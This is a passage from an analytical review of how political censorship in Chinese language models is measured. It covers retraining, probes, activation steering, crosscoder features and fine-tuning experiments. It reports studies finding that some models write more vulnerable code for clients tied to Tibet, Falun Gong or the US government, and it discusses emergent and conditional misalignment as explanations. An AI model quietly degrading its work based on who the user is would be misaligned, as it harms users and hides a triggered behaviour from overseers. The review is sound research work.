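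| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | Answers with propaganda, on 803 prompts | 22% | 0.9% |

Each company tested its own product, and the anoni.net community had found no outside replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's figures by 1 November.

Interpretic and Nous both started with Qwen3.8-27B, but Interpretic reports a censorship rate of 86.7% for it and Nous reports a propaganda rate of 22%. Interpretic used Pan and Xu's questions, in Chinese, and counted every answer that a language model judged censored. Nous took its prompts from English-language documents, included milder subjects such as education, and did not count refusals or omissions as propaganda. Each figure may be right for what it measures, but neither is a general rate of censorship for the model.

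In Interpretic's test, the original model censored 98 of the 113 sensitive questions and the modified one only 4. The company says that it made a "targeted weight edit" and gives few other details. If the edit added no information about Chinese politics, any correct facts in the new answers must have come from the original training. But Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may not be correct, and it does not say on its model page which model judged the answers or whether people checked the judgments. Pan and Xu's set also contains questions that are less sensitive, which could be used to test whether the edit changed the model's answers in general, but the published figures cover only the 113.

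Hirundo's retraining changed more than the model's political answers. When the original Qwen3-Coder was told that its client was an American defence contractor, attackers could exploit 70% of the programs it wrote, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. After the retraining, this gap was no longer statistically significant, though another comparison still showed a gap. Hirundo says it cannot tell whether anyone created the original gap on purpose. The result suggests that the retraining changed how the model responds to named countries and organisations, rather than only removing rules about censored topics.

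Retrained models have done less well in outside tests than in their makers' own tests. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China and endorsed official positions less often, but the original lean "can still creep out".

### Why retrained models are imperfect controls

A retrained model differs in two ways from the same model without censorship training, and these differences distort the comparison in opposite directions.

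Perplexity and Interpretic both started from chat models, so some effects of Chinese post-training may survive in their modified versions. If so, simply comparing each modified model with its original would understate the effect of the censorship training. Neither Perplexity's 40,000 prompts nor Interpretic's edit replaced the pretraining corpus, so any remaining refusals or slant might also come from that corpus. Testing the original base model would help distinguish the effects of post-training from those of the corpus.

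Retraining can also push a model past neutral. Nous says it trained Arete-27B "to reinforce Western values", with an American model, Inkling, as its teacher. The drop in propaganda from 22% to 0.9% therefore comes from both removing one political influence and adding another. Suppose that, without censorship training, Qwen3.8-27B would still have produced propaganda in 8% of its answers because of its corpus. Censorship training would then account for 14 of the 21 points, and the other 7 would come from Nous's retraining overriding the corpus.

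The rise in Arete's fact score from 2.32 to 2.98 has the same ambiguity. The model may have stated facts it had already learned, or it may have learned them from Inkling. Nous removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, but related prompts could still have taught the model some of the same facts. GLM 5.3, which was not retrained abroad, scored slightly higher than the retrained Qwen.

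For the same reason, successful retraining does not show that censorship training caused the original behaviour. Retraining can reverse a slant whether it came from the corpus or from the developer's post-training. Waight and colleagues made a Western model more favourable to China by training it on state news, and training it on frank answers would probably have made it less favourable again. Casademunt and colleagues avoided adding frank answers by retraining Qwen3 on unrelated material.

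A developer abroad could avoid the leftover effects of censorship training by starting from a Chinese base model and giving it ordinary Western post-training, with no special material about China. The Dolphin models, a series of community versions of Qwen 2, may come close to this. Willison reports that Lin tested some of them and found no significant sign of the Chinese restrictions. If Dolphin's developers started from the base model, this is evidence that Qwen 2's corpus did not produce its refusals by itself. But the test was informal, and a model that no longer refuses may still slant its answers.

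## Evidence from inside the model

When a retrained model gives frank answers, the facts in them may come from its original training or from the retraining. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by studying the original model's reasoning and activations. Such studies help determine whether information missing from a model's answers is also missing from the model, and whether its political restrictions are just part of its general safety tuning.

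### Reasoning compared with final answers

Comparing a reasoning model's written thinking with its answer can reveal facts that the model has learned but leaves out of the answer, as in the earlier example of QwQ and Tiananmen.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) made this comparison on a larger scale. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China, and asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. As controls, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the September 11 attacks and global warming.

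They did not count facts, so the audit cannot show what share of the facts R1 left out. Instead, they counted how many of the words in each topic's name appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

relevance score = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning × 100

For 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one of these words and the answer contained none. For another 12 topics (1.9%), DeepSeek's service returned an error or an empty reply. Neither happened with the control topics, but there were only 20. If R1 left the subject out of its answer equally often on every topic, the chance of seeing no such case among 20 would still be about 9%. The scores overall are better evidence, because they were significantly lower for the sensitive topics than for the controls.

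The user's prompt contained the topic's words, so the model could repeat them in its reasoning without having any information about the topic. The answers, which omit the topic, are harder to explain by a gap in the training data. A model with no information about a protest might reply that it has none or invent an account, but either reply would normally mention the protest. Omitting it altogether looks more like a learned reaction to the topic. Qiu and colleagues report that most of these cases involved criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

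In a second test, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. On topics about particular events, R1's answers often lacked words that V3 had used, such as "fact" (58 times) and "transparency" (52 times). They interpret this as suppression. But the words most often missing also included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which V3 may have picked up from R1's notes on how to write the answer. V3 also has restrictions, so it is not a neutral standard.

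External filters are another possible cause. The error message "Content Exists Risk" evidently came from DeepSeek's service, and filters might have affected some of the other replies too. But *R1dacted*, which studied censorship in the model itself, also found that R1 mostly gave stock answers on sensitive subjects instead of refusing.

Comparing reasoning with answers cannot reveal a fact that is absent from both. About a quarter of the prompts on historical issues produced an off-topic or blocked answer, yet R1's answers in this group stayed close to those V3 generated from the same reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may have strayed from the question because of filtering in the base model, biased training data or both.

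Comparing a model's answers in different languages gives clearer evidence of withheld knowledge. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese but answered all of Frank's questions accurately in English, so it had learned the facts.

This evidence suggests that gaps in the training data are not the only explanation, at least for famous events. False answers about obscure people may still come from a lack of knowledge, since small models from non-Chinese companies also make many factual errors. In Frank's Chinese-language test, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gave wrong facts almost as often as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

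### What a linear probe can detect

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a prompt from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and assigns a label according to the total:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The h values are the activations, and the w values are weights learned from labelled examples. If the probe works on new prompts, the activations contain the information it was trained to find.

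Frank trained probes to distinguish 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 controls, and they scored 100% in all nine models, at every layer tested. These scores are weak evidence that the models represent political sensitivity, because probes in Qwen3-8B also scored 100% at distinguishing food from technology, and even at reproducing randomly shuffled labels from the third layer onward. Each layer of Qwen3-8B produces 4,096 activations per token, so the probe had 4,096 weights and only 48 examples to fit, which lets it match almost any set of labels.

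Testing the probe on a topic left out of its training is more informative. Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. At the best layer, average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50% on prompts not used in training, which is the accuracy expected from guessing.

These scores are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. When accuracy was averaged over a fixed range of middle and later layers instead, it fell from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4 and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Phi-4. Some of the tests also used only two prompts.

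The probes still found something that the sensitive topics have in common, but it may only be that they concern China or its government, since the control prompts were about subjects unconnected with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding harmless questions about Chinese rivers or cooking to the controls would help rule this out.

Microsoft's model also scored 99.0% at its best layer, so a high score is not evidence of Chinese censorship training. A high score shows that a model distinguishes these subjects from others, which it could have learned to do from any corpus that mentions them. The score does not establish whether the model has learned what happened at Tiananmen or how it will answer questions about it.

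### Political and safety directions

If political restriction were just general safety tuning, a model might represent politically sensitive questions and harmful requests in similar ways. Frank tested this by comparing two directions in activation space. A direction is the average difference between the activations for two groups of prompts:

political direction = average for sensitive prompts − average for political controls

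safety direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows Frank's results at three depths. Frank estimated the safety direction from 120 pairs of prompts.

| Model | Layers 4–6 | Layers 15–18 | Layers 26–30 |
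|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.93 | 0.51 | −0.07 |

In four of the five models, the directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine never rose above about 0.07, although Yi's reached −0.14 in the early layers. GLM-4's result depends on the prompts. Its highest early-layer cosine was 0.93, but this fell to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero, when Frank used a broader set of political questions. The number of safety prompts also matters. An earlier estimate from only eight pairs gave Yi a cosine of 0.83.

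Frank concludes that most of these models handle political censorship separately from safety, but the cosines are weak evidence for this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The political direction also captures a difference in subject rather than the difference between answering and refusing. Questions about Tiananmen and requests for a bomb recipe could have perpendicular directions even if the same mechanism refused both. Phi-4-mini's directions were perpendicular too, although Frank attributes Phi-4's political refusals to ordinary safety tuning.

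Changing a direction's influence while a model writes is a more direct test, because it can show whether the direction affects the answer. When Frank suppressed the safety direction in Qwen3-8B, political refusals also disappeared. This suggests that the two kinds of restriction share some machinery after all, though Frank treats that only as a hypothesis. But human readers still classified 35% of the answers as refusals across the intervention strengths tested, so the effect was either incomplete or limited to some strengths.

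Suppressing the political direction had different effects in different models. Frank reports that it produced accurate answers in GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and the distilled DeepSeek model. But human readers rated 15 of these models' 32 answers accurate before the intervention and 17 afterwards, and the number of evasive answers fell from six to four. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Qwen3-8B instead began to give false answers. It replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and it replaced the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period under Mao when criticism was allowed, with Waterloo. Frank says that 72% of the answers named a wrong event or date, but in the detailed results 39% named a wrong event and 20% a wrong date. The 72% apparently includes another 14% that went off topic altogether.

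The model probably didn't make these errors because it lacked the facts. Casademunt and colleagues recovered many suppressed facts from another Qwen3 model, and Alibaba's training data is very unlikely to have caused a model to confuse Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. The intervention probably disrupted the model's representation of what the question was about. A model can therefore give a false answer while its weights contain the right one, and failing to recover facts in this way does not show that they are missing.

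The results here also depended on the choice of prompts. A direction based on Tiananmen questions eliminated Qwen3-8B's refusals on that topic, but one based on eight topics reduced its overall refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18%. This suggests that the model's restrictions are tied to particular topics rather than to a single internal signal for political sensitivity.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that turn a recognised subject into a refusal. Frank examined attention heads, which move information between the tokens of a prompt, using political questions for Qwen3-8B and harmful requests for Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In each model, one head in a middle layer seemed to help start the refusal, and later heads strengthened it. Disabling that head weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi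 and two of three in Gemma.

This similarity is to be expected if developers use the same techniques for political and safety training. It does not show that a single model uses the same heads for both, because Frank studied the two kinds of refusal in different models. The internal effects also do not translate directly into behaviour. Phi still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests with its first head disabled.

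### Refusal by topic or by wording

A model's refusals can also help distinguish political restriction from general caution. Frank found that Chinese models refused even neutral questions about sensitive topics, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only hostile ones.

Frank's follow-up study shows that the restriction can be narrow. Of 120 political questions in 15 categories, Qwen3-8B refused all eight about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. General caution is unlikely to produce refusals so concentrated on one event. But this concentration also means that almost all the evidence of refusal by topic in this model comes from the Tiananmen questions.

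The evidence that Phi-4 responds to wording is weaker. In Frank's comparison of languages, Phi-4 refused no questions in English and 18.8% in Chinese. The Chinese set contained only the two most hostile of the four levels of wording. If Phi-4's refusals came from that set, none could have been to neutral questions, and its apparent response to wording could be a result of the study's design.

Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their requests differed only in the country they were about. The Chinese models refused far more of the requests about China, and a more provocative tone cannot explain the difference.

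A general tendency to refuse requests for help with organising people could explain only part of the effect. Asking for such help raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 8 points for activities with no political content and by 27 points for political activities.

Liu and colleagues asked ByteDance's Doubao to classify requests by how much they involved organising other people, without asking it to help with any of them. Doubao still refused to classify about 85% of the requests for political organising in China, but none of the matching non-political ones.

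Counting only refusals can understate this sensitivity to topic. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about a foreign democracy shrank from 62 points to about 20. But the models also gave more evasive replies, such as redirecting users to official channels. These made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap again.

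### Looking for features that differ between models

Probes and directions require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a crosscoder to search for differences between two models without specifying a subject. A crosscoder learns a large set of features, which are patterns that can be added together to reconstruct both models' activations on the same text. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour.

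An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn features that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model and left the other 90% shared:

first model's activations ≈ shared features + first model's own features

second model's activations ≈ shared features + second model's own features

One study compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using activations from the models' middle layers on 100 million pairs of tokens. Half of the text came from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The study used 131,072 features, with about 6,550 reserved for each model. Claude described the features and flagged those that seemed relevant to safety or ideology.

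Among Qwen's own features, the researchers found one they call "CCP alignment". A version of it appeared in all six crosscoders they trained on this pair, including an ordinary one. Narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending appeared in only some of the six. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

To test what the main feature did, the researchers strengthened or weakened it while Qwen answered 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Falun Gong and the origins of Covid-19. Claude rated each answer from 1 (openly discusses the subject) to 5 (obvious propaganda), with refusals near the middle. Strengthening the feature made Qwen's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and weakening it made them less favourable. The same changes had almost no effect on Llama. The researchers show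 these effects as curves without stating a single effect size, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its exact size.

When asked about 4 June 1989, Qwen normally declined to answer. With the feature weakened, it described widespread protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. With the feature strengthened, it said that the government's policies had aimed to maintain "social stability and national unity". The same feature can therefore influence both refusals and steered answers, and weakening it recovered information that the model had already learned.

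The feature also seems specific to China. Strengthening it while Qwen answered questions about controversial subjects in other countries made the model start talking about the Communist Party. A general tendency towards propaganda or national pride would probably not have this effect.

### Whether the features come from post-training or the corpus

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where these features came from. Qwen and Llama differ in their corpora, architecture and post-training, so finding a feature in only one of them does not show which difference caused it.

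A feature can also appear exclusive to one model even when the two models don't differ in knowledge or behaviour. The researchers gave each feature an exclusivity score based on whether they could transfer its effect to the other model. Qwen's government-alignment feature received the highest score, but so did features for leap-year calculations and the programming framework Django. Llama presumably can handle both subjects but represents them differently. Both models also had supposedly exclusive features for hacking and sexual content.

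The American exceptionalism feature is a reason to take the corpus explanation seriously. Meta has no obvious reason to train Llama to assert American superiority, but plenty of English web pages make that claim. If ordinary text can produce that feature, Chinese state media in the training data could produce one for official Chinese positions.

The effect on refusals points more towards post-training, because news text is an unlikely source of refusals. One plausible explanation is that Qwen learned the subject and the official phrases in pretraining, and post-training then linked them to refusals and approved answers. The published tests fit this explanation but do not show when the link formed.

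Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar feature when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model. DeepSeek made that model by distilling R1 into Qwen3-8B itself, so this is not an independent replication.

The activation-matched comparison described earlier is better evidence for the effect of post-training, because its chat model and base model were both from the Qwen family. A crosscoder could in principle be used to compare Qwen3-8B with its own base model. If the base model already had the government-alignment feature, and strengthening it there produced official phrases but no refusals, then the phrases probably came from the corpus and the refusals from post-training. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that real differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version can be hard to isolate with their method.

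## Fine-tuning experiments that reproduce the restriction

Researchers can also study where a restriction comes from by trying to reproduce it. They take several copies of a model that discusses Chinese politics freely, then fine-tune one on censored answers and the others on equal amounts of different material. As in Waight and colleagues' experiment with state news, a consistent difference between the copies must come from the added material, though here that material is answers rather than raw text.

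### The copies to compare

The simplest comparison would be between the censored copy and the original model, but almost any fine-tuning can change a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports fine-tuning two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B only on sports team preferences, one on a "coastal" set and the other on a "southern" set. The coastal copy was expected to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative, but the two gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions, and both occasionally gave radical ones. With only the southern copy, it would have been easy to attribute the change to the southern teams.

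A full study of censorship training therefore needs several control groups, or arms, each with its own training material.

| Added training material | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | Any further fine-tuning has this effect |
| Chinese text without politics | The Chinese language, or Chinese habits of writing, make the model evasive |
| Refusals on matched non-political topics | Learning to refuse one narrow subject makes a model refuse others |
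| General safety examples | Ordinary caution about weapons or fraud spreads to politics |
| State-approved answers without refusals | Official framing is enough, and the model needs no lessons in refusing |
| Frank answers to the censored questions | Any training on these subjects changes the model |

Each control copy tests one explanation, which remains possible if the copy behaves like the censored copy and becomes much less likely if it behaves like the copy trained on ordinary examples. The frank copy, trained to answer candidly, only shows whether the subject matter by itself causes side effects.

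For the matched refusals, a researcher could pair "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with a question about what happened at a football final. Frank's 32 pairs, which each match a question about China with one about a foreign parallel, would allow a stricter version in which the model learns to refuse questions about Kent State and the other parallels. In 29 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its parallel, while a Google model answered all 64 questions neutrally. If a copy trained to refuse the parallels also refused to discuss Tiananmen, it would have learned to avoid state violence in general.

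The number of censored examples should be realistic. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions for a model to decline, about half of them political. If that is accurate, the censored copy would need a few thousand political refusals among a much larger number of ordinary examples.

A copy trained to refuse questions about Tiananmen will probably refuse them, so it is more informative to test for behaviours that its training didn't cover. For example, it might refuse to help with a petition in Guangzhou but help with the same petition in Canada, as the models did in Liu and colleagues' tests. Training one copy on censored answers in Chinese and another on censored answers in English would also show how well censorship carries over between languages. When *R1dacted* translated the prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors in English, R1 censored 99.6%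 of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. *R1dacted* suggests that this order may reflect how much attention each language received in training.

The starting model matters too. Meta's Llama is a common choice for a model without Chinese restrictions, but *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 also refuses political content with negligible malicious intent, so researchers would have to measure its refusals before fine-tuning it. They could also repeat the experiment on a Chinese base model, which would fill in the two-by-two table of corpora and post-training described earlier.

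No published study appears to include all these arms. Even a complete study would show only that training on censored answers can produce the behaviour, not that Alibaba or DeepSeek trained their models this way. The evidence that they did would be stronger if the fine-tuned model matched a real Chinese model in many details that its training examples did not specify.

### Llama and Qwen models trained on R1's answers

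DeepSeek ran something close to one arm of this experiment for a different purpose. It made six smaller distilled models, called students, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1 to make them reason. *R1dacted* tested all six students on its 10,030 prompts, all of which R1 censors.

| Student | Share of prompts censored |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.26% |
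| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.29% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.30% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.25% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.15% |

The Llama students are the most informative because a Qwen student may have learned its official answers from Alibaba instead of R1. If a Llama student had repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan thousands of times, R1's answers would have been the obvious source. The researchers also dropped any prompt that a Llama 3 model flagged as unsafe, so Llama's own tendency to refuse unsafe prompts is an unlikely cause of refusals. The larger Llama student censored only about 15 replies, so by this measure R1's censorship hardly carried over.

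A few replies do look inherited. One student answered a question about Tiananmen by introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1 and giving the same apology as R1. In *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student refused a question about early Covid-19 cases in that same wording after an empty reasoning section, and R1's own censored replies also skip the reasoning. Alibaba's training is unlikely to have produced this combination by chance, so DeepSeek's samples probably included some censored answers.

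The low rates may also miss subtler steering, because the researchers counted stock answers and refusals and questioned the students only in English. In Frank's test, most of the Chinese answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student were propaganda, so a low rate in English doesn't mean a student is neutral in Chinese. Because that propaganda may have come from Qwen, asking the Llama students the same questions in Chinese would be a better test of what R1 passed on.

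### Thirty answers about Taiwan

*R1dacted* also describes an experiment that varied the number of censored answers in a student model's training data. The researchers added 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 prompts about Taiwan, with R1's censored replies, to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mixture. They then tested the copies on 200 other prompts about Taiwan, 200 prompts from ten other sensitive categories, and science questions.

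With 30 added examples, the copy censored 191 of the 200 Taiwan prompts (95.5%), and with ten it censored 82%. When the researchers replaced the ten stock answers with a single repeated refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%, perhaps because one fixed sentence is easier to learn than varied answers. A developer would therefore need very few examples to restrict a topic, and the quickest method would produce refusals rather than steered answers.

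The training hardly affected the model's other abilities. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the copy trained on 30 censored examples scored 81.2%, compared with 84.6% for the copy trained on none, and it scored slightly higher on two other tests. But copies trained on more Taiwan examples censored more prompts in the other sensitive categories. They also answered science questions without reasoning first more often, apparently because they had learned to leave the reasoning section empty along with the censorship.

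The spread to other categories suggests that a developer doesn't need to write an example for every banned topic. A copy trained on matched refusals, such as refusals of 30 questions about football, is needed to tell whether the other categories were affected because they were political or because the model had learned to refuse more of everything. The choice of starting model is a bigger problem, because Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which steered most of its Chinese answers in Frank's test. The 30 examples may have strengthened an existing restriction rather than created one. Running the same experiment on Llama would help to settle this.

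The results also help explain why DeepSeek's students censored so little. Ten examples made up about 1% of the training data in the Taiwan experiment. The same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be about 8,000, and DeepSeek may have included far fewer answers about Chinese politics.

A model built on a Chinese model's weights inherits much more of its restriction than one trained on its answers. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) tested small models that decide which requests an AI system may handle. Two American companies, Perplexity and Cloudflare, built theirs on Qwen. On 496 matched pairs of requests, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points out of 100 more worthy of restriction than similar requests about other places. Cloudflare's gap was 15.8 points, while a comparable OpenAI model's was −0.2. However, Leybovich works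 for Hirundo, which has an interest in finding a problem, and Google's model, which isn't built on Qwen, also had a gap, of 5.1 points. Because the weights contain what Qwen learned in both pretraining and post-training, the result does not show which stage produced the restriction.

### Narrow political answers with wide effects

The study closest to the full design does not concern China. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. All three sets used the same dry academic style, so only the slant differed. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked each copy about unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and medicine.

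Both slanted copies shifted on subjects that their training didn't cover, one by an average of 0.19 to the right on the study's scale and the other by an average of 0.17 to the left. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. The balanced copy also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so comparing the slanted copies only with the original would have overstated the effect of the right-leaning answers and understated that of the left-leaning ones.

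Fine-tuning seems to have made the model less restrained in general, as well as shifting its opinions. On questions designed to draw out extreme left-wing views, the right-leaning copy scored 0.31 for extremity, compared with 0.11 for the original. It scored 0.28 on questions designed to draw out extreme right-wing views.

The effect was smaller under more realistic conditions. Google's Gemma 3 shifted by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary ones, the left-leaning copy of GPT-4.1 kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning copy remained clearly shifted on only two of ten subjects. Chinese companies presumably mix their political examples with far more ordinary material, so an experiment that used only political examples would probably overstate the effect of the companies' training.

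Similar spreading could explain why Chinese models insert official rhetoric into answers about other countries. CEIAS found that they did this when asked about human rights in Estonia, but did not determine the cause. Teaching a model approved answers about human rights in China might unintentionally produce such answers about Estonia. Foreign ministry statements in the corpus could also produce them. To distinguish these causes, researchers could train one copy of a Western model only on state-approved answers about China and another on state news, then ask both copies CEIAS's questions.

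### Insecure code for clients in Tibet

The effects of censorship training might spread beyond political answers. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure programs when the prompt mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model, so DeepSeek's external filters did not affect the results.

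The test used 50 coding tasks and varied only a phrase in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) about who the program was for. The 121 versions of the phrase combined clients such as a bank or a hospital with descriptions such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong". CrowdStrike sent each combination of task and phrase five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the security of the code. A human checked 85 of its grades, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

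R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive phrase. The rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the program, whereas Western models almost always complied.

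The figure for Tibet is uncertain. It rests on 250 responses, and if the baseline does too, chance would produce an increase this large about 1.4% of the time. Even an unbiased model would therefore be expected to show one or two such increases in 120 comparisons with the baseline. The similar results for three groups disliked by Beijing are better evidence than any single percentage. The result for Falun Gong has another problem, because CrowdStrike could grade only the programs that R1 agreed to write. If R1 refused more of the simple tasks, the remaining code would look worse for that reason alone.

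### Emergent misalignment and its rivals

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for particular clients, and suggests emergent misalignment as an explanation. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original case, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, which suggests the model had learned from the apparent intent behind the code and not just from the code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise found that training GPT-4o on bad advice in one field made it misbehave widely, while training it on good advice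 in the same field did not.

CrowdStrike suggests the reverse effect, in which political training leads to bad code. R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with negative things, and so written worse code in response to them. But emergent misalignment usually affects a model's behaviour in general, whereas R1's code got worse only when certain words appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) partly answers this objection. It found that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, seemed almost normal on standard tests. But it still gave misaligned answers to two of eight questions when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training. A prompt that mentions Tibet might similarly resemble R1's censorship training closely enough to make its code worse.

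It is less clear whether training on censored answers would cause emergent misalignment, because the examples in the known cases were harmful or deceptive. A polite refusal to discuss Tibet may not suggest ill will towards Tibetans, though an official text denouncing separatists might. The effect may also depend on the length of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with more than a million responses, attributes emergent misalignment to overtraining. An experiment on censorship should therefore test the copies at several points during fine-tuning.

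A simpler explanation is that the phrases about the client distracted the model, since they have nothing to do with the coding task and irrelevant text can make a model's work worse. Irrelevance alone doesn't explain the results, because phrases about banks and hospitals did less damage than phrases about Tibet, but unusual or emotionally charged phrases might distract a model more. CrowdStrike included a useful control for this by requesting programs for the Islamic State, which is as charged a subject as Falun Gong but is condemned by other governments as well as Beijing. Its report doesn't give a vulnerability rate for that control.

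General caution would also lead to poor code for the Islamic State. In one case, R1's reasoning called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and considered whether helping it was against policy, before turning to the technical task. A model that is close to refusing may give a worse answer. Ordinary safety tuning could therefore worsen the code written for any controversial client, and censorship training would then matter only because it adds to the groups the model treats as controversial.

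Pretraining data could produce the same pattern without any censorship training. If Chinese text mostly mentions Uyghur organisations as threats, a model could learn that negative association. The cause might not be political, since a small community group's website may have weaker code than a bank's, and a model may imitate the difference.

One of CrowdStrike's results is hard to reconcile with its explanation that pro-government training causes the insecure code. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's answers showed largely the same code biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. But *R1dacted* reports that this model censored only 0.15% of the prompts that R1 censors. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, a model that learned almost none of the censorship should show a weaker bias. Perhaps training on R1's answers transferred a bias that English refusal tests don't detect.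 Or perhaps Llama already wrote worse code for these clients, because of its corpus or because irrelevant details in a prompt easily affect its output. Repeating CrowdStrike's test on the Llama model from which DeepSeek started would show whether training on R1's answers made any difference.

### Removing the alignment from Qwen3-Coder

The American consulting company Booz Allen (2026) tested four Chinese coding models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. The stated clients included an American defence contractor and, as a neutral control, a football fan club. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told that it was for the US government, with the largest increase, 130%, in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen does not claim that anyone put the flaws there deliberately,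 according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

The same article gives the models' refusal rates on politically sensitive coding tasks: 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 32% for Kimi K2.5, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 80% for MiniMax M2.5 and 2% for Claude. If refusal rates reflect how much censorship training a model has had, and that training caused the vulnerable code, MiniMax should have had the largest increase, but Qwen3-Coder did. An American government client is also not a censored topic in the way that Tibet is, so censorship training could explain this result only if it made a model hostile to Beijing's rivals in general.

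Luria's article describes Hirundo's own test, which doesn't need a language model as judge. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service for storing private secrets, changing only the client. It then ran each program and attacked it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo tested 190 programs for most clients, and 70 for each client when the prompt also asked for secure code.

| Comparison | More vulnerable | Less vulnerable |
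|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US or Chinese defence contractor | 70% (US) | 59% (Chinese) |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong democracy group or neutral client | Nearly half (Hong Kong) | About a third (neutral) |
| Hackable when asked for secure code: US contractor or neutral client | 74% (US) | 59% (neutral) |

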